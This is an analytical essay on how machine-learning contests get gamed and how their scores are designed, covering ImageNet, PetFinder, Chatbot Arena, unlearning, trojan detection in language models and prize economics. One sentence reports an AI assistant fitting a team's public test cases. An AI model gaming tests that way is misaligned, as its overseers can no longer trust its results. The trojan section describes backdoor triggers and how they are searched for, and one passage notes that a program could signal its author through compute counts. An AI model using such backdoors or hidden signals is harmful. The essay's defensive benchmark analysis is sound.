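ImageNet's annual contest tested how well programs could classify photographs into 1,000 categories. Its test server allowed two submissions a week. According to ImageNet's organisers (2015), a team from the Chinese company Baidu used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015. The limit would have allowed about 48 in that period. The team made more than 40 of those submissions in five days in March.

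The organisers ruled that Baidu's results were not directly comparable with other teams' and asked the company to stay away for 12 months. Baidu dismissed the team's leader, whom AIwire's *Ex-Baidu Researcher Ren Wu Denies Wrongdoing* (2015) identifies as Ren Wu. He argued that the server's notice, "you cannot make more than 2 submissions per week", applied to each person, which would have allowed his five-author team around 260 submissions. He admitted that the team had twice made more than ten submissions in a week, which broke the rule even on his reading. An organiser can avoid this dispute by writing "your team" instead of "you" in the notice.

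The extra submissions could have affected the ranking, although probably not by much. Baidu reported an error rate of 4.58%, compared with Google's 4.8%. On 100,000 test images, an error rate near 4.6% has a standard error of about 0.07 percentage points. If all 200 submissions had been equally good and their errors independent, the best would have looked 0.18 points better than it was, which is most of Baidu's lead over Google. But the systems were probably similar and made similar errors, so luck alone would have contributed much less. The organisers pointed out that the team could also have used the scores to decide which methods to develop further, and nobody can calculate how much that helped.

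### PetFinder's hidden answers

PetFinder.my, a Malaysian pet adoption site, used a Kaggle contest to find programs that could predict how quickly animals would be adopted. The winning team, BestPetting, received $10,000. In January 2020, nine months after the contest closed, Kaggle disqualified it.

Benjamin Minixhofer, who had finished sixth, discovered the fraud while helping the site put the winning programs to use. Vice's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal* reports that the team had obtained the test answers, probably by scraping them from a website, and hidden them in its code behind functions with dull names such as "get_dict". The program used a stolen answer for only one pet in ten, to keep the score believable. Minixhofer calculated that without the stolen answers, the program would have scored about 0.43 and come around 100th. Vice gives the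 winning score as 0.912 out of 1, which is doubtful because correct answers for a tenth of the pets could hardly have raised the score that far.

Kaggle permanently banned Pavel Pleskov, the team member it held mainly responsible, and he lost his job at the software company H2O.ai. The private test set did not expose the cheating because the team had stolen those answers too. Testing the program on pets listed after the deadline would have exposed it, since nobody could have scraped those answers in advance. Minixhofer recommended that Kaggle make all winning code public.

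### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks language models by having users choose the better of two anonymous answers. Users keep writing new prompts, so there is no fixed test set to overfit. A developer can still benefit from random variation by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best score.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. Developers did not have to publish the scores of variants they abandoned. To measure the advantage this gave, the researchers secretly entered the same model twice. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059.

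LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replied that the identical models' confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap between their scores was ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but a developer who publishes only the higher score benefits from the noise. The intervals were about 21 points either way. If they were 95% intervals, the highest score among 27 identical models would on average be a little over 20 points too high. Votes cast after publication should gradually reduce this error. Singh and colleagues' simulations also include real differences between variants, but the paper gives the gain as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 from 20 in another, so the size of the gain is unclear.

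LMArena also said that any developer could submit as many private variants as capacity allowed, and that large laboratories submitted more because they developed more models. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, the operators called it "a positive thing" if testing helped developers match people's preferences. This is a reasonable defence of choosing a variant that really is better, provided the public gets the same model, which did not happen with Llama 4. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the operators said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was a version customised for human preference. Under its current policy, Arena (2026) requires developers to confirm in writing that the model tested before release is identical to the one they will release, and it removes models that differ.

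Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score, including those of private variants, and limiting each developer to perhaps three variants at a time. Publishing every score would do more than the limit, because readers who could see all 27 scores could allow for the selection themselves. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

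### Public and hidden networks in the white-box challenge

In Phase 1 of the white-box challenge, the grader ran every submission on 50 public networks and 50 hidden ones. Only the public networks counted toward the leaderboard, and the organisers used the hidden ones to look for overfitting.

In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, the participant marius_binner pointed out that submission #321819 used exactly the same number of FLOPs on every hidden network but a varying number on the public ones. This would be very unlikely if the program treated all networks alike, but easy to produce if it recognised the public networks and handled them differently. Such a program could have stored answers, since the final-layer answers for 50 networks are only 12,800 numbers and Phase 1 did not count loading stored data as compute. The FLOP counts are not enough to determine what the program did, and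 the organisers' reply explained the rules without discussing the entry.

Two other entries scored far ahead of everyone else, at 9.5 × 10⁻¹¹ and about 1.5 × 10⁻⁹. Since the compute multiplier is never below 0.1, the first had a raw error of at most 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. A plain sampler would need about 43 million runs of the network to be that accurate, but the budget allowed only 62,600. Both entries disappeared in the rescore that closed Phase 1 in August 2026, while nearly all other scores stayed the same. One of these entrants reappeared in 32nd place with an ordinary score of 1.34 × 10⁻⁷.

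The August update of *A technique census of Phase 1* describes the two entries as "removed, not explained". The original census cites an analysis by amalgonim that found that memorising the public half, an obvious explanation, was not enough to account for such scores. A bug in the FLOP counter is another possibility. Without an explanation from the organisers, other entrants cannot tell which behaviour to avoid, and researchers cannot rule out that one of the entries contained a real discovery.

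Some overfitting was less deliberate. The participant kaileh57 used a threshold to decide which nearly inactive neurons to ignore. Values between 0.022 and 0.025 improved results on the development networks but worsened them on 24 fresh networks, so kaileh57 kept the threshold at 0.020. Another team found that its AI assistant had been fitting the public test cases.

### The private re-evaluation

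Prizes depend entirely on a later run with networks that no submission has encountered. The organisers told marius_binner that each team could choose up to two submissions for it, and that they would otherwise take the team's two best from the public leaderboard. They generate the new networks from secret seeds, with the same width, depth and budget as before. Stored answers are useless on these networks, as is anything entrants have learned about the 50 hidden ones. Entrants might have learned something about those because marius_binner could see how much compute an entry used on each hidden network, so a program could in principle have sent its author information by varying its operation count.

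Choosing how many networks to use is harder. The 256 final-layer averages from one network share the same weights and are not independent, so the 12,800 averages from 50 networks may not meet Roelofs and colleagues' guideline of 10,000 examples. Team Puffi found that its control variate cut the error by 17.6% on 50 networks, with a 95% interval from 7.8% to 26.3%. With that much uncertainty, 50 networks cannot reliably separate Team Puffi's public score of 9.1 × 10⁻⁸ from kaileh57's 9.7 × 10⁻⁸. Narrowing the interval to three percentage points either way would take roughly 500 networks. The organisers said they would use statistical analysis to set the number of networks, so that close entries could be told apart.

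By the same figures, the Ladder's margin on 50 networks would have been almost 5% for a change like Team Puffi's, so the leaderboard would have hidden many of the entrants' small but real improvements. Since the prizes depended on fresh networks anyway, showing ordinary scores was probably the better choice.

Honest entries may score worse in the re-evaluation, because its fresh networks may be harder than the 50 on the leaderboard. The participant keenanpepper compared those 50 with the larger set they seemed to come from and found them unusually easy. Only 0.19% of 20,000 random resamples had an average error as low. The organisers should therefore suspect overfitting only when an entry's score falls much further than those of similar methods. They will also learn more about ednacob's undocumented entry, which moved from third to first on the public leaderboard when the two extreme entries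 disappeared.

### What fresh test cases cannot catch

Testing on fresh cases from the same distribution does not expose an entry that exploits a flaw in the scoring itself. If a program makes the FLOP counter miss half of its operations, it gets the same advantage on every network. To find such a flaw, someone has to read the code or audit the counter. The participant mliston reported one such bug and did not select the affected entry for the re-evaluation, but the entry stayed in 11th place on the public leaderboard.

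Fresh cases also don't reveal when a method works only on the kind of problem in the test. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a language model on different mixtures of data. Raising the share from Chatbot Arena from zero to 70% increased the win rate on a test of Arena-style prompts from 23.5% to 49.9%, but had limited benefit on other tasks. New prompts from Arena's users would have confirmed the improvement. The model had become better at answering such prompts, so only a test from a different distribution could show how narrow the gain was.

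The white-box challenge has the same limitation. The Alignment Research Center ultimately wants to analyse trained networks, but the organisers draw networks at random and will practically never draw one that resembles a trained network, however many they draw.

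## When the metric stands in for a safety property

In the white-box challenge, the grader can run a network often enough to measure its true average output. Many safety properties have no such reference value. An organiser cannot directly observe whether a model has unlearned someone's photograph, or whether an attacker has tampered with the model. The organiser has to score something measurable that usually accompanies the property, and entrants then optimise that measure.

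### Measuring forgetting by attacks that fail

In the scenario for the 2023 NeurIPS unlearning competition, a company has trained a model to guess people's ages from photographs, and some of those people ask it to delete their data. The company can easily delete the files, but the photographs have already shaped the model. The organisers wanted programs that would quickly make the model resemble one retrained without those photographs.

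Training involves chance, so two runs on the same data produce slightly different models. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares the distribution of models that an entry produces with the distribution that retraining produces. Under its definition of unlearning, no outcome may be more than e^ε times as likely under one process as under the other, apart from a small allowance δ. If ε and δ are both zero, nobody can tell an unlearned model from a retrained one.

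Nobody can calculate ε exactly for a neural network, so the grader estimated it by attacking. It ran each entry 512 times and compared the results with 512 retrained models. For each deleted photograph, it recorded how confident every model was in the correct age group. This gave two sets of 512 numbers, which the grader tried to tell apart with simple rules, such as guessing "unlearned" whenever the confidence exceeded a threshold. Each rule has a false positive rate (FPR) and a false negative rate (FNR), which give the estimate

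ε = max{ ln[(1 − δ − FPR)/FNR], ln[(1 − δ − FNR)/FPR] }

The grader kept the largest ε that any rule achieved. If we ignore δ, a rule whose false positive and false negative rates are both 50% gives ε = 0. Rates of 20% give ln 4, or 1.39, and rates of 10% give ln 9, or 2.20.

Each photograph earned points according to its ε, and the points halved with every step of 0.5. A photograph at 2.20 therefore earned a quarter as much as one at 1.39. The average over all deleted photographs was the forgetting score F, and the final score was

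F × (accuracy on retained data / retrained model's accuracy) × (accuracy on test data / retrained model's accuracy)

A successful attack is good evidence that the model has not forgotten, but a failed attack is weaker evidence that it has, because a better attack might succeed. The grader examined only one number per photograph, while the definition of forgetting covers the model's weights and everything anyone could compute from them. The organisers kept the attacks secret during the contest so that entrants would not design programs to defeat those particular attacks.

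### Why the organisers multiplied

One hypothetical program barely changes the model, while another makes it forget fairly well but lowers its accuracy. Forgetting is measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Forgetting | Retained-data ratio | Test-data ratio | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barely changes the model | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Forgets, but loses accuracy | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.29 |

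An average puts the first program ahead, although it hardly did what the users asked. The product gives the second program almost three times the first's score. Averaging lets a team make up for failing on one criterion by doing well on the others, whereas a factor close to zero keeps a product low however good the other factors are.

Although the factors are multiplied together, some affect the score more than others because they vary much more. If an entry lowered ε by 0.5 for every photograph, F would double. The entry could then lose 29% of its accuracy on both retained and test data and still keep about the same score, since 0.71 × 0.71 is about a half. Few companies would accept an age predictor that much less accurate in exchange for a 0.5 reduction in ε.

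Sebastian Oleszko's entry came closest to exploiting this. It reset 99% of the weights in the main layers and then trained the model again on the retained data. Of the leading methods, it had the highest forgetting score, but the accuracy factors also reduced its final score the most.

The halving rule also favors improvements for people who are already better protected. Lowering one photograph's ε from 2 to 1.5 earns about 17 times as many points as lowering another's from 6 to 4, although the second person is much easier to identify. At ε = 6, some outcome can be about 400 times as likely under one process as under the other. Triantafillou and colleagues found that some photographs stayed near that level under every method they tested. They had considered scoring each entry by its worst photograph, but many methods had similar worst cases, so the score would barely have distinguished them.

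### The leading unlearning methods under other tests

The contest attracted 1,121 teams. Most of the best entries first damaged the model to erase what it had learned from the deleted photographs, for example by resetting layers or adding random noise, and then repaired it by training on the retained data. The winning entry, Fanchuan, instead pushed the model's predictions for deleted photographs towards uniform guessing. It then alternated between making the model's outputs on deleted and retained photographs less alike and training on the retained ones.

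To save computation, the organisers started all 512 runs of an entry from the same trained model. When they later started each run from a different trained model, Fanchuan's forgetting score rose. Fanchuan adds no noise, so its runs from a single starting point probably produced models too similar to each other to resemble independently retrained ones. The shortcut favoured methods that add randomness. Triantafillou and colleagues found that the ranking was stable across the more thorough versions of the evaluation.

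Several of the top entries also beat published methods. The organisers tried to make this comparison fair by tuning the published methods on the contest's score, testing up to 27 settings for each. But the entrants had eleven weeks to develop methods for that score, while researchers had designed the published methods with other measures in mind.

In the most informative test, the organisers ran the methods on a dataset of handwritten characters, cut to the same size as the photograph collection. With the contest settings unchanged, Oleszko's fourth-placed method was by far the best. The organisers tried 27 settings for Fanchuan and found none that worked well. They had to remove a weighting rule written for the contest's ten age groups before they could run the third-placed entry. More tuning might have made these methods work better, but the contest ranking would have been little help to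 someone choosing a method for a new deletion problem.

Entrants could not have learned this from the private leaderboard, because it used a new random split of people into retained and deleted groups but took the photographs from the same collection.

The methods also compared differently under other measures. Researchers often judge unlearning by the accuracy gap, the difference between the unlearned and retrained models' accuracy on the deleted data. The retrained model was right on 85.6% of the deleted photographs. A baseline that only trained a little more on the retained data was right on 93.6%, so it did badly by this measure as well as by F. But several methods with similar accuracy gaps had very different forgetting scores. Two models can be right equally often and still be distinguishable by their confidence in particular photographs. The leading methods also came out in a different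 order on a simple attack that tries to tell deleted photographs from ones the model never saw, although the error bars were too wide to rank them.

Research on unlearning has drawn on the contest. *Deep Unlearn* (2024), a benchmark of unlearning methods for image classifiers, cites write-ups by six of the top seven teams. The contest's measure is harder to adopt, because a company that uses unlearning to avoid retraining one model would have to train hundreds to check whether the unlearning had worked.

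### Planted triggers and accidental ones

A trojan is a hidden behaviour that an attacker has trained into a model. The model behaves normally until it receives a particular trigger phrase, then produces an output the attacker chose. According to NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)*, the Trojan Detection Challenge aimed to improve methods for detecting such hidden functionality in language models.

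The organisers planted 1,000 triggers in each test model, ten for each of 100 target outputs. They gave entrants all the targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and asked for the other 800 triggers. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, describe the score as the average of two measures:

score = (recall + attack success) / 2

For recall, the grader took each planted trigger, found the most similar phrase among the entrant's guesses and measured how many word sequences they shared. For attack success, it gave the entrant's phrases to the model and measured how closely the output matched the target. Any phrase that produced the target counted toward attack success, even if no one had planted it.

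The best entry in Maloyan and colleagues' comparison had an attack success of 0.987 and a recall of 0.167. Random sentences resembling the known triggers would have had a recall of 0.14 to 0.17, because ordinary sentences share some words by chance. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, whose team won the track for smaller models, report in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (2024) that no participant identified the planted triggers.

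These two results average 0.577, so an entry could earn more than half of the maximum score without finding any trojans. If we take 0.15 as the recall expected by chance, the entry achieved only about 2% of the possible improvement over chance.

Attack success was easier to achieve because so many phrases count. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces can receive about 10⁴⁷ different ten-piece inputs. If only one in 10⁴⁰ of them produced a given target, there would be ten million accidental triggers and only ten planted ones. An entrant with access to the weights can calculate which changes to a phrase make the target more likely and keep improving the phrase until it works, but this search will nearly always end at an accidental trigger.

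Straznickas and colleagues tested this by starting their search at planted triggers they already knew. On the final version of the smaller model, the search stayed at the planted trigger in only about a third of cases. In the rest, it moved to a nearby phrase that produced the target more reliably. The organisers had trained the final models to resist this kind of search, and on the earlier practice model it stayed at the planted trigger in only 5.5% of cases. A method that looks for the phrase most likely to produce the target will therefore usually move away from the correct trigger, even if it starts there.

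Attack success is useful to a developer who wants to know whether anyone could make the model misbehave. But a developer who suspects tampering needs recall, because blocking the accidental triggers would leave the attacker's phrase working.

Replacing the average with a product would have reduced the top score from 0.577 to 0.165, which better reflects the achievement, but it would not have improved the ranking. Most participants had an attack success close to 1, so the order of the leaders depended largely on differences in recall that were no bigger than luck could produce. When no entry does better than chance on a factor, that factor cannot rank them, however the formula combines it with the others. Readers would have learned more from seeing the two measures reported separately, with the chance level beside recall.

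In the challenge's other track, entrants tried to make a safety-trained model behave badly. For this track, the organisers had people check the automatic scores. Mazeika (2023), in *TDC 2023 Update*, says that manual evaluation decided the final order of the top ten.

Even perfect recall would not have shown that a method could find trojans in practice, because real defenders will not have a list of the attacker's targets, some of the triggers and a clean copy of the model. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition*, which introduces a related contest on image classifiers, says that trojans let the organisers check whether an explanation is right, since they know what they planted, but that many real faults may not resemble trojans. It describes such a benchmark as a basic sanity check.

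Later researchers have tried to distinguish real triggers from accidental ones, which the 2023 entrants could not do. In *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025) add a verification stage that rewords or perturbs a candidate phrase to see which kind it behaves like. They call their results promising. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that the difference between attack success and recall grows with model size, but leaves testing this on larger models to future work.

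### A trend that reversed

The Inverse Scaling Prize, which ran in 2022 and 2023, offered up to $250,000 for examples of tasks on which larger language models perform worse than smaller ones (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, *Inverse Scaling*, 2023). Its aim was to learn about future models. Larger models usually perform better, so such a task may reveal a fault in how developers train them, and a fault that grows with size will matter more in later systems.

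An entrant submitted at least 300 questions with correct answers, and the organisers plotted the performance of several families of models against the computation used to train them. Reviewers then assessed the task with a rubric:

| Criterion | What a grand prize required |
|---|---|
| Strength | Performance falls at every increase in size |
| Generality | The trend appears in every model family tested |
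| Importance | Significant consequences for research or deployment |
| Novelty | The result is surprising and teaches something new |
| Coverage | The questions cover almost all important versions of the task |
| Reproducibility | A fresh set of questions gives a similar or stronger trend |

To win a grand prize, an entry had to meet a high standard on every criterion in the rubric. The rubric also guarded against some easy ways to produce a falling curve. For example, an entrant could have swapped the answers to simple true-or-false questions so that better models appeared to do worse. The organisers had people answer a sample of each winning task, and those answers matched the submitted ones at least 98% of the time. The organisers also tested entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind to catch questions that exploited the quirks of one model family.

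The organizers received 99 submissions and awarded 11 third prizes of $5,000, but no second prize or grand prize. Many entries had a clear downward trend but did not show convincingly that the failure would matter in the real world. If the organizers had ranked entries by the steepness of the curve, they would have awarded the grand prize anyway.

One winning task inserted "not" into ordinary questions, such as what a beagle is not a type of, with "dog" and "pigeon" as the choices. Small models were right about half the time, as random guessing would be. Larger models could identify a beagle as a dog but didn't account for the "not", so they were wrong more often.

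Soon afterwards, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested the 11 winning tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which was trained with about four and a half times as much computation as any model in the contest. As model size increased, performance fell and then rose again on six tasks, rose throughout on one, and kept falling on only four.

Their tentative explanation is that each task contains an easier "distractor task". In the beagle question, the distractor is answering what a beagle is. A model that can do neither task scores 50%, one that can do only the distractor scores close to 0%, and one that accounts for the "not" can approach 100%. The contest's models had covered the first part of this curve, where performance gets worse.

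The organisers could not have detected the reversal with the private models, because these were in the same size range as the public ones. They could use them to test whether a trend held for other developers' models, but they also wanted to know whether it would hold for larger models. To test that, they would have needed to hold back a model larger than any the entrants could use.

On several of the tasks where PaLM reversed the decline, the largest model still did no better than the smallest or scored close to chance. Adding one worked example to the prompt ended the decline on all four tasks where performance still fell with size, which suggests that the models had often misunderstood the task. McKenzie and colleagues report that GPT-4, released in 2023, did well on several of the winning tasks but still did badly on one that asked it to give a famous quotation a different ending. They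 also found that performance on a task about ignoring instructions hidden in the input first improved with model size and then declined.

These models are now several generations old, but researchers still look for the effect. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) builds tasks on which models do worse when they spend more computation on an answer. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) finds 115 questions in standard benchmarks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones, in four model families. It reports a very large average effect on those questions, but choosing questions because larger models do worse on them will produce a large effect, so the consistency across families is better evidence.

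### Labels for robust reasoning

The Fields Model Initiative's 2026 *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* asks entrants to judge the reasoning behind a model's answer. They must tell which models solve a problem robustly and which rely on a spurious pattern, a feature of the problem that happens to go with the right answer. The models come from submissions to the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), a competition for AI systems that solve unseen mathematical problems. The main phase of the challenge ended on 25 October, and the organisers scheduled a workshop for 11 December.

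The metric is plain accuracy, so its validity depends on the labels. The robust model for a problem is the highest-ranked AIMO entry that passes all of the organisers' checks. The spurious model is the highest-ranked entry that they have found to rely on a spurious pattern, by changing the problem and observing the effect. The organisers therefore have direct evidence for the spurious label, but the robust label means only that their checks found nothing. If a model relied on a pattern that nobody had thought to test, the organisers would label it robust, and an entrant whose method discovered the pattern would lose a point for correctly identifying the model as spurious.

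The faults here arose naturally, which makes them more relevant to safety than planted trojans. However, the organisers are less certain of the correct answers than they are with trojans, where they know what was planted.

An entrant could achieve high accuracy without understanding a model's reasoning. A program could repeat the organisers' procedure, changing the problem slightly and checking whether the answer changes as it should, without examining the model's internals. It might also learn to recognise particular models if the same few appear with the same label on many problems. The organisers could check for this by testing some models that are not in the practice data, but they promised that the practice data would cover every type of model in the test.

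The challenge's page describes the task in one place as classifying a single model and in another as picking the robust model from a pair. Guessing gives 50% accuracy in both versions, but the second is easier. Suppose a method gives each model a suspicion score with a standard deviation of 1, and spurious models score 1 point higher on average than robust ones. With the best possible threshold, the method classifies single models correctly with probability Φ(0.5), or 69%. When it compares two models, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of √2, so it picks correctly with probability Φ(1/√2), or 76%. The pair format raises the method's accuracy by seven percentage points, but a developer with only one model to check would get the lower figure.

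### Charging for wrong reports

The AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, asked teams to build systems that find and repair security flaws in open-source software without human help. Maintainers of such software want real flaws found and fixed, but they also have to read every false report. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) deals with this by combining a sum with a product:

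challenge score = accuracy multiplier × (discovery + repair + assessment + bundles)

The terms in the sum reward different skills, so a team can be weak at one and still score. Before any reduction for time, a team earns 2 points for an input that demonstrates a flaw, 6 for a working patch and 1 for a correct verdict on someone else's report. These values fall by up to half as time runs out. Teams can also link related findings in a bundle. Correctly pairing a patch with the flaw it repairs adds half of their combined value, so finding and fixing the same flaw can earn 12 points instead of 8.

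The multiplier applies to the whole sum and depends on r, the share of a team's counted submissions that are accurate:

accuracy multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

Suppose a team submits ten correct patches immediately, for 60 points, along with some wrong ones.

| Wrong submissions | Share accurate | Multiplier | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 60 |
| 1 | 91% | 0.9999 | 60.0 |
| 10 | 50% | 0.94 | 56.3 |
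| 30 | 25% | 0.68 | 41.0 |
| 90 | 10% | 0.34 | 20.6 |

The multiplier lowers the score sharply when most submissions are wrong, but the first few wrong ones have almost no effect. This team would gain by submitting ten more doubtful patches even if only one of them worked. It would then have 11 correct patches out of 20, a multiplier of 0.96 and a score of 63.3. A maintainer might not think one more good patch was worth reading nine useless ones. With an exponent of 1 instead of 4, submitting the same ten patches would reduce the score from 60 to 36.3.

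A multiplier also cannot lower a score of zero, so a system that has found no flaws in a program can guess without losing points. One working patch among 20 attempts would earn 1.1 points. Subtracting a fixed amount for each wrong submission would discourage such guessing, but it might also discourage teams from attempting difficult programs.

DARPA chose not to lower the multiplier when a patch builds but fails the software's ordinary tests, because human programmers also revise their patches after failed tests. Such a patch still earns no points. A patch that repairs no known flaw does lower the multiplier.

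A successful patch has to stop every crash that the organisers' inputs and all the teams' inputs cause through the flaw it targets. A patch that blocks only the input its author knew about will fail if a rival has found another way to trigger the flaw. The rules also forbid fixes that hide a problem, such as removing every instruction that frees memory so that none is freed twice.

The final still counted a security flaw only if an input could make the program crash in the organisers' test setup, because a grader can reproduce a crash automatically. A flaw that let a stranger read private files without causing a crash would earn no points, so teams had no reason to look for it.

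## How prize money shifts effort and risk

Developing an entry can take weeks, and most entrants win nothing. Contest theory, a branch of economics, studies how people behave when everyone puts in effort but only a few win prizes. It can help an organiser decide how to divide a fixed prize fund. The division affects how hard entrants work and whether they improve a known method or gamble on a new one.

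AIcrowd announced these prizes for the white-box challenge:

| Prize | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First place by score | $25,000 | $50,000 |
| Second place | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Third place | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Judged prize for the best algorithmic contribution | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Total | $50,000 | $100,000 |

In each round, half of the money went to first place and 80% to the top three. In Phase 2, an entrant would gain $30,000 by moving from second place to first, but nothing by moving from last place to fourth. If two entries are too close to separate, the organisers test them on more networks. According to AIcrowd's challenge page, they break any remaining tie using compute use and the error over all layers. An entry like skye_nygaard's, which returned zeros for most layers, could lose a prize in this tie-break, although those layers don't otherwise count.

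### Paying for effort without winning

Suppose that n entrants compete for a prize V, and that entrant i spends xᵢ on the contest, counting time as money. In 1980 the economist Gordon Tullock proposed a formula for the probability that entrant i wins, now called the Tullock success function:

pᵢ = xᵢʳ / (x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ + … + xₙʳ)

The exponent r measures how strongly effort affects the result. If r is 0, everyone has the same chance whatever they do. If r is 1, the contest works like a raffle, in which someone who buys twice as many tickets as a rival is twice as likely to win.

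An entrant's expected profit is pᵢV − xᵢ. With r = 1, and X standing for everyone else's total spending, an entrant should keep spending until one more dollar of effort adds exactly one dollar of expected prize money. This happens when XV/(x + X)² = 1. If all entrants are alike, X = (n − 1)x, and each spends

x = (n − 1)V/n²

Ten entrants competing for $80,000 would each spend $7,200 and win $8,000 on average, for an expected profit of $800. With r = 0.5, luck would matter more, so each would spend half as much. An organiser can therefore encourage effort by ranking entries more precisely, for example by testing them on more hidden networks.

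In an all-pay contest, luck plays no part and the greatest effort always wins. It resembles an auction in which every bidder pays, including the losers. An entrant who wins prize Vⱼ ends up with

Vⱼ − cᵢγ(xᵢ)

and an entrant who wins nothing ends up with −cᵢγ(xᵢ). Here cᵢ is low for able entrants, and the function γ describes how the cost rises with effort. If γ is linear, every further unit of effort costs the same. If it is convex, each further unit costs more than the last, and if it is concave, each costs less.

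### One large prize or several

Francis Galton asked in 1902 how to divide £100 between first and second prizes. He proposed a ratio of three to one but did not say what the organiser was trying to achieve. *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests* (Moldovanu and Sela, 2001) answers the question for an organiser who wants the greatest total effort. If each extra unit of effort is no harder for entrants than the last (linear or concave costs), all the money should go to first place. If each extra unit is harder than the last (convex costs), several prizes may be better.

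The result applies to all-pay contests with at least three entrants. Each entrant knows their own ability and the distribution from which abilities are drawn, but not the other entrants' abilities. Entrants care only about their average winnings, so they are indifferent to risk.

A larger first prize makes everyone work harder, especially the ablest entrants, who are most likely to win it. A larger second prize encourages entrants of middling and low ability. But it makes the ablest work less, because coming second is no longer such a loss. In one of Moldovanu and Sela's examples, three entrants have linear costs, with c spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. Their equations give these levels of effort for a total prize of 1:

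| Cost per unit of effort | One prize | Two equal prizes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (ablest) | 1.55 | 0.61 |
| 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Average over all abilities | 0.45 | 0.39 |

Dividing the prize reduces average effort by 15%, because the ablest entrants cut back by more than the others add.

If the cost of effort rises with the square of effort, the best split in the same example gives about 63% of the prize money to first place and 37% to second. By my calculation, which integrates the paper's formula over all abilities, average effort is about 4% higher than with a single prize, but the most able possible entrant works 25% less.

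That difference matters to a research organiser. The organiser in Moldovanu and Sela's model wants to maximise total effort, while the Alignment Research Center mainly wanted the best algorithm. Extra prizes may therefore be a poor choice, even with convex costs, if they discourage the people most likely to produce that algorithm.

In machine learning contests, each further improvement probably takes more effort than the last. 504aldo's switch to third-order statistics improved the score 18-fold, but the next five changes together improved it only fourfold. Moldovanu and Sela describe a $20 prize that the economist Avinash Dixit offered to the student who clapped the longest. They report that the pain of clapping grows at a sharply increasing rate over time, and they recommend several prizes.

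### A novel method against a known one

These models treat effort as a single quantity, but entrants also choose how much risk to take. Suppose ten entrants compete for $80,000. If they all use the known method, each has the same chance of winning. A novel method beats everyone with probability 15% and otherwise finishes last.

If the winner takes the whole $80,000 prize, the known method is worth an average of $8,000 to each entrant when all ten use it. A lone entrant who tries the novel method has a 15% chance of winning, which is worth an average of $12,000. If the top five share the money equally, the known method is still worth $8,000, but the novel method has a 15% chance of only $16,000, which is worth $2,400.

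More generally, a lone novel attempt with success probability q is worth more than the known method if

q > V/(nV₁)

where V is now the total prize money and V₁ is the first prize. With ten entrants, q has to exceed 10% if the winner takes all and 50% if five share equally. Phase 2 of the white-box challenge also paid $80,000 by rank, with $50,000 for first place, so the threshold would be 16%. The novel method in the example would fall just short, at $7,500. An additional 2.5% chance of the $20,000 judged prize would make up the difference.

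The threshold falls as the number of entrants grows. With 92 teams, as on the Phase 2 leaderboard at one point, it would be only 1.7%. But real teams don't have equal chances. A team with a 40% chance of first place using a known method would need a novel method that worked more than 40% of the time. A team with no realistic chance of a prize loses nothing by trying a risky method. Large first prizes therefore encourage risk mainly among teams that are behind, and some of those teams may be less able to make a difficult idea work.

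Entrants in the white-box challenge saw their public scores before choosing a final entry, so they could also test a novel method while keeping a known one in reserve. A failed experiment would take time but would not lower their rank.

| Division of $80,000 | Known method only | Novel method only | Novel method, with the known one in reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | $8,000 | $12,000 | $18,800 |
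| $50,000, $20,000 and $10,000 | $8,000 | $7,500 | $14,300 |
| Top five share equally | $8,000 | $2,400 | $9,200 |

For an entrant who can fall back on a known method, trying the novel one is worth an extra $10,800 if the winner takes the whole prize, but only $1,200 if five entrants share it equally. If developing the novel method takes $2,000 of additional work, only the equal split discourages entrants from trying it.

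### When several entrants try something new

A novel attempt becomes less valuable as more entrants make one. Suppose the winner takes the whole prize, nobody keeps a method in reserve, and each novel attempt succeeds or fails independently. If more than one succeeds, the successful entrants are equally likely to win.

| Entrants trying a novel method | Value of each novel attempt | Value of the known method to each of the others | Chance that at least one attempt succeeds |
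|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12,000 | $7,556 | 15% |
| 4 | $9,560 | $6,960 | 48% |
| 6 | $8,305 | $7,543 | 62% |
| 7 | $7,765 | $8,549 | 68% |
| 8 | $7,275 | $10,900 | 73% |

Seven entrants will try something new. The seventh gets $7,765 by doing so, compared with $7,543 for staying with the known method. An eighth would get only $7,275 by switching, compared with $8,549 for staying.

The number of entrants who try a novel method falls quickly as the extra effort it requires increases. If the method costs $2,000 more to develop than the known one, four entrants will try it, and the chance of at least one success falls from 68% to 48%. At $3,000, three will try it. Above $4,000, nobody will, because even a lone attempt gains only $4,000.

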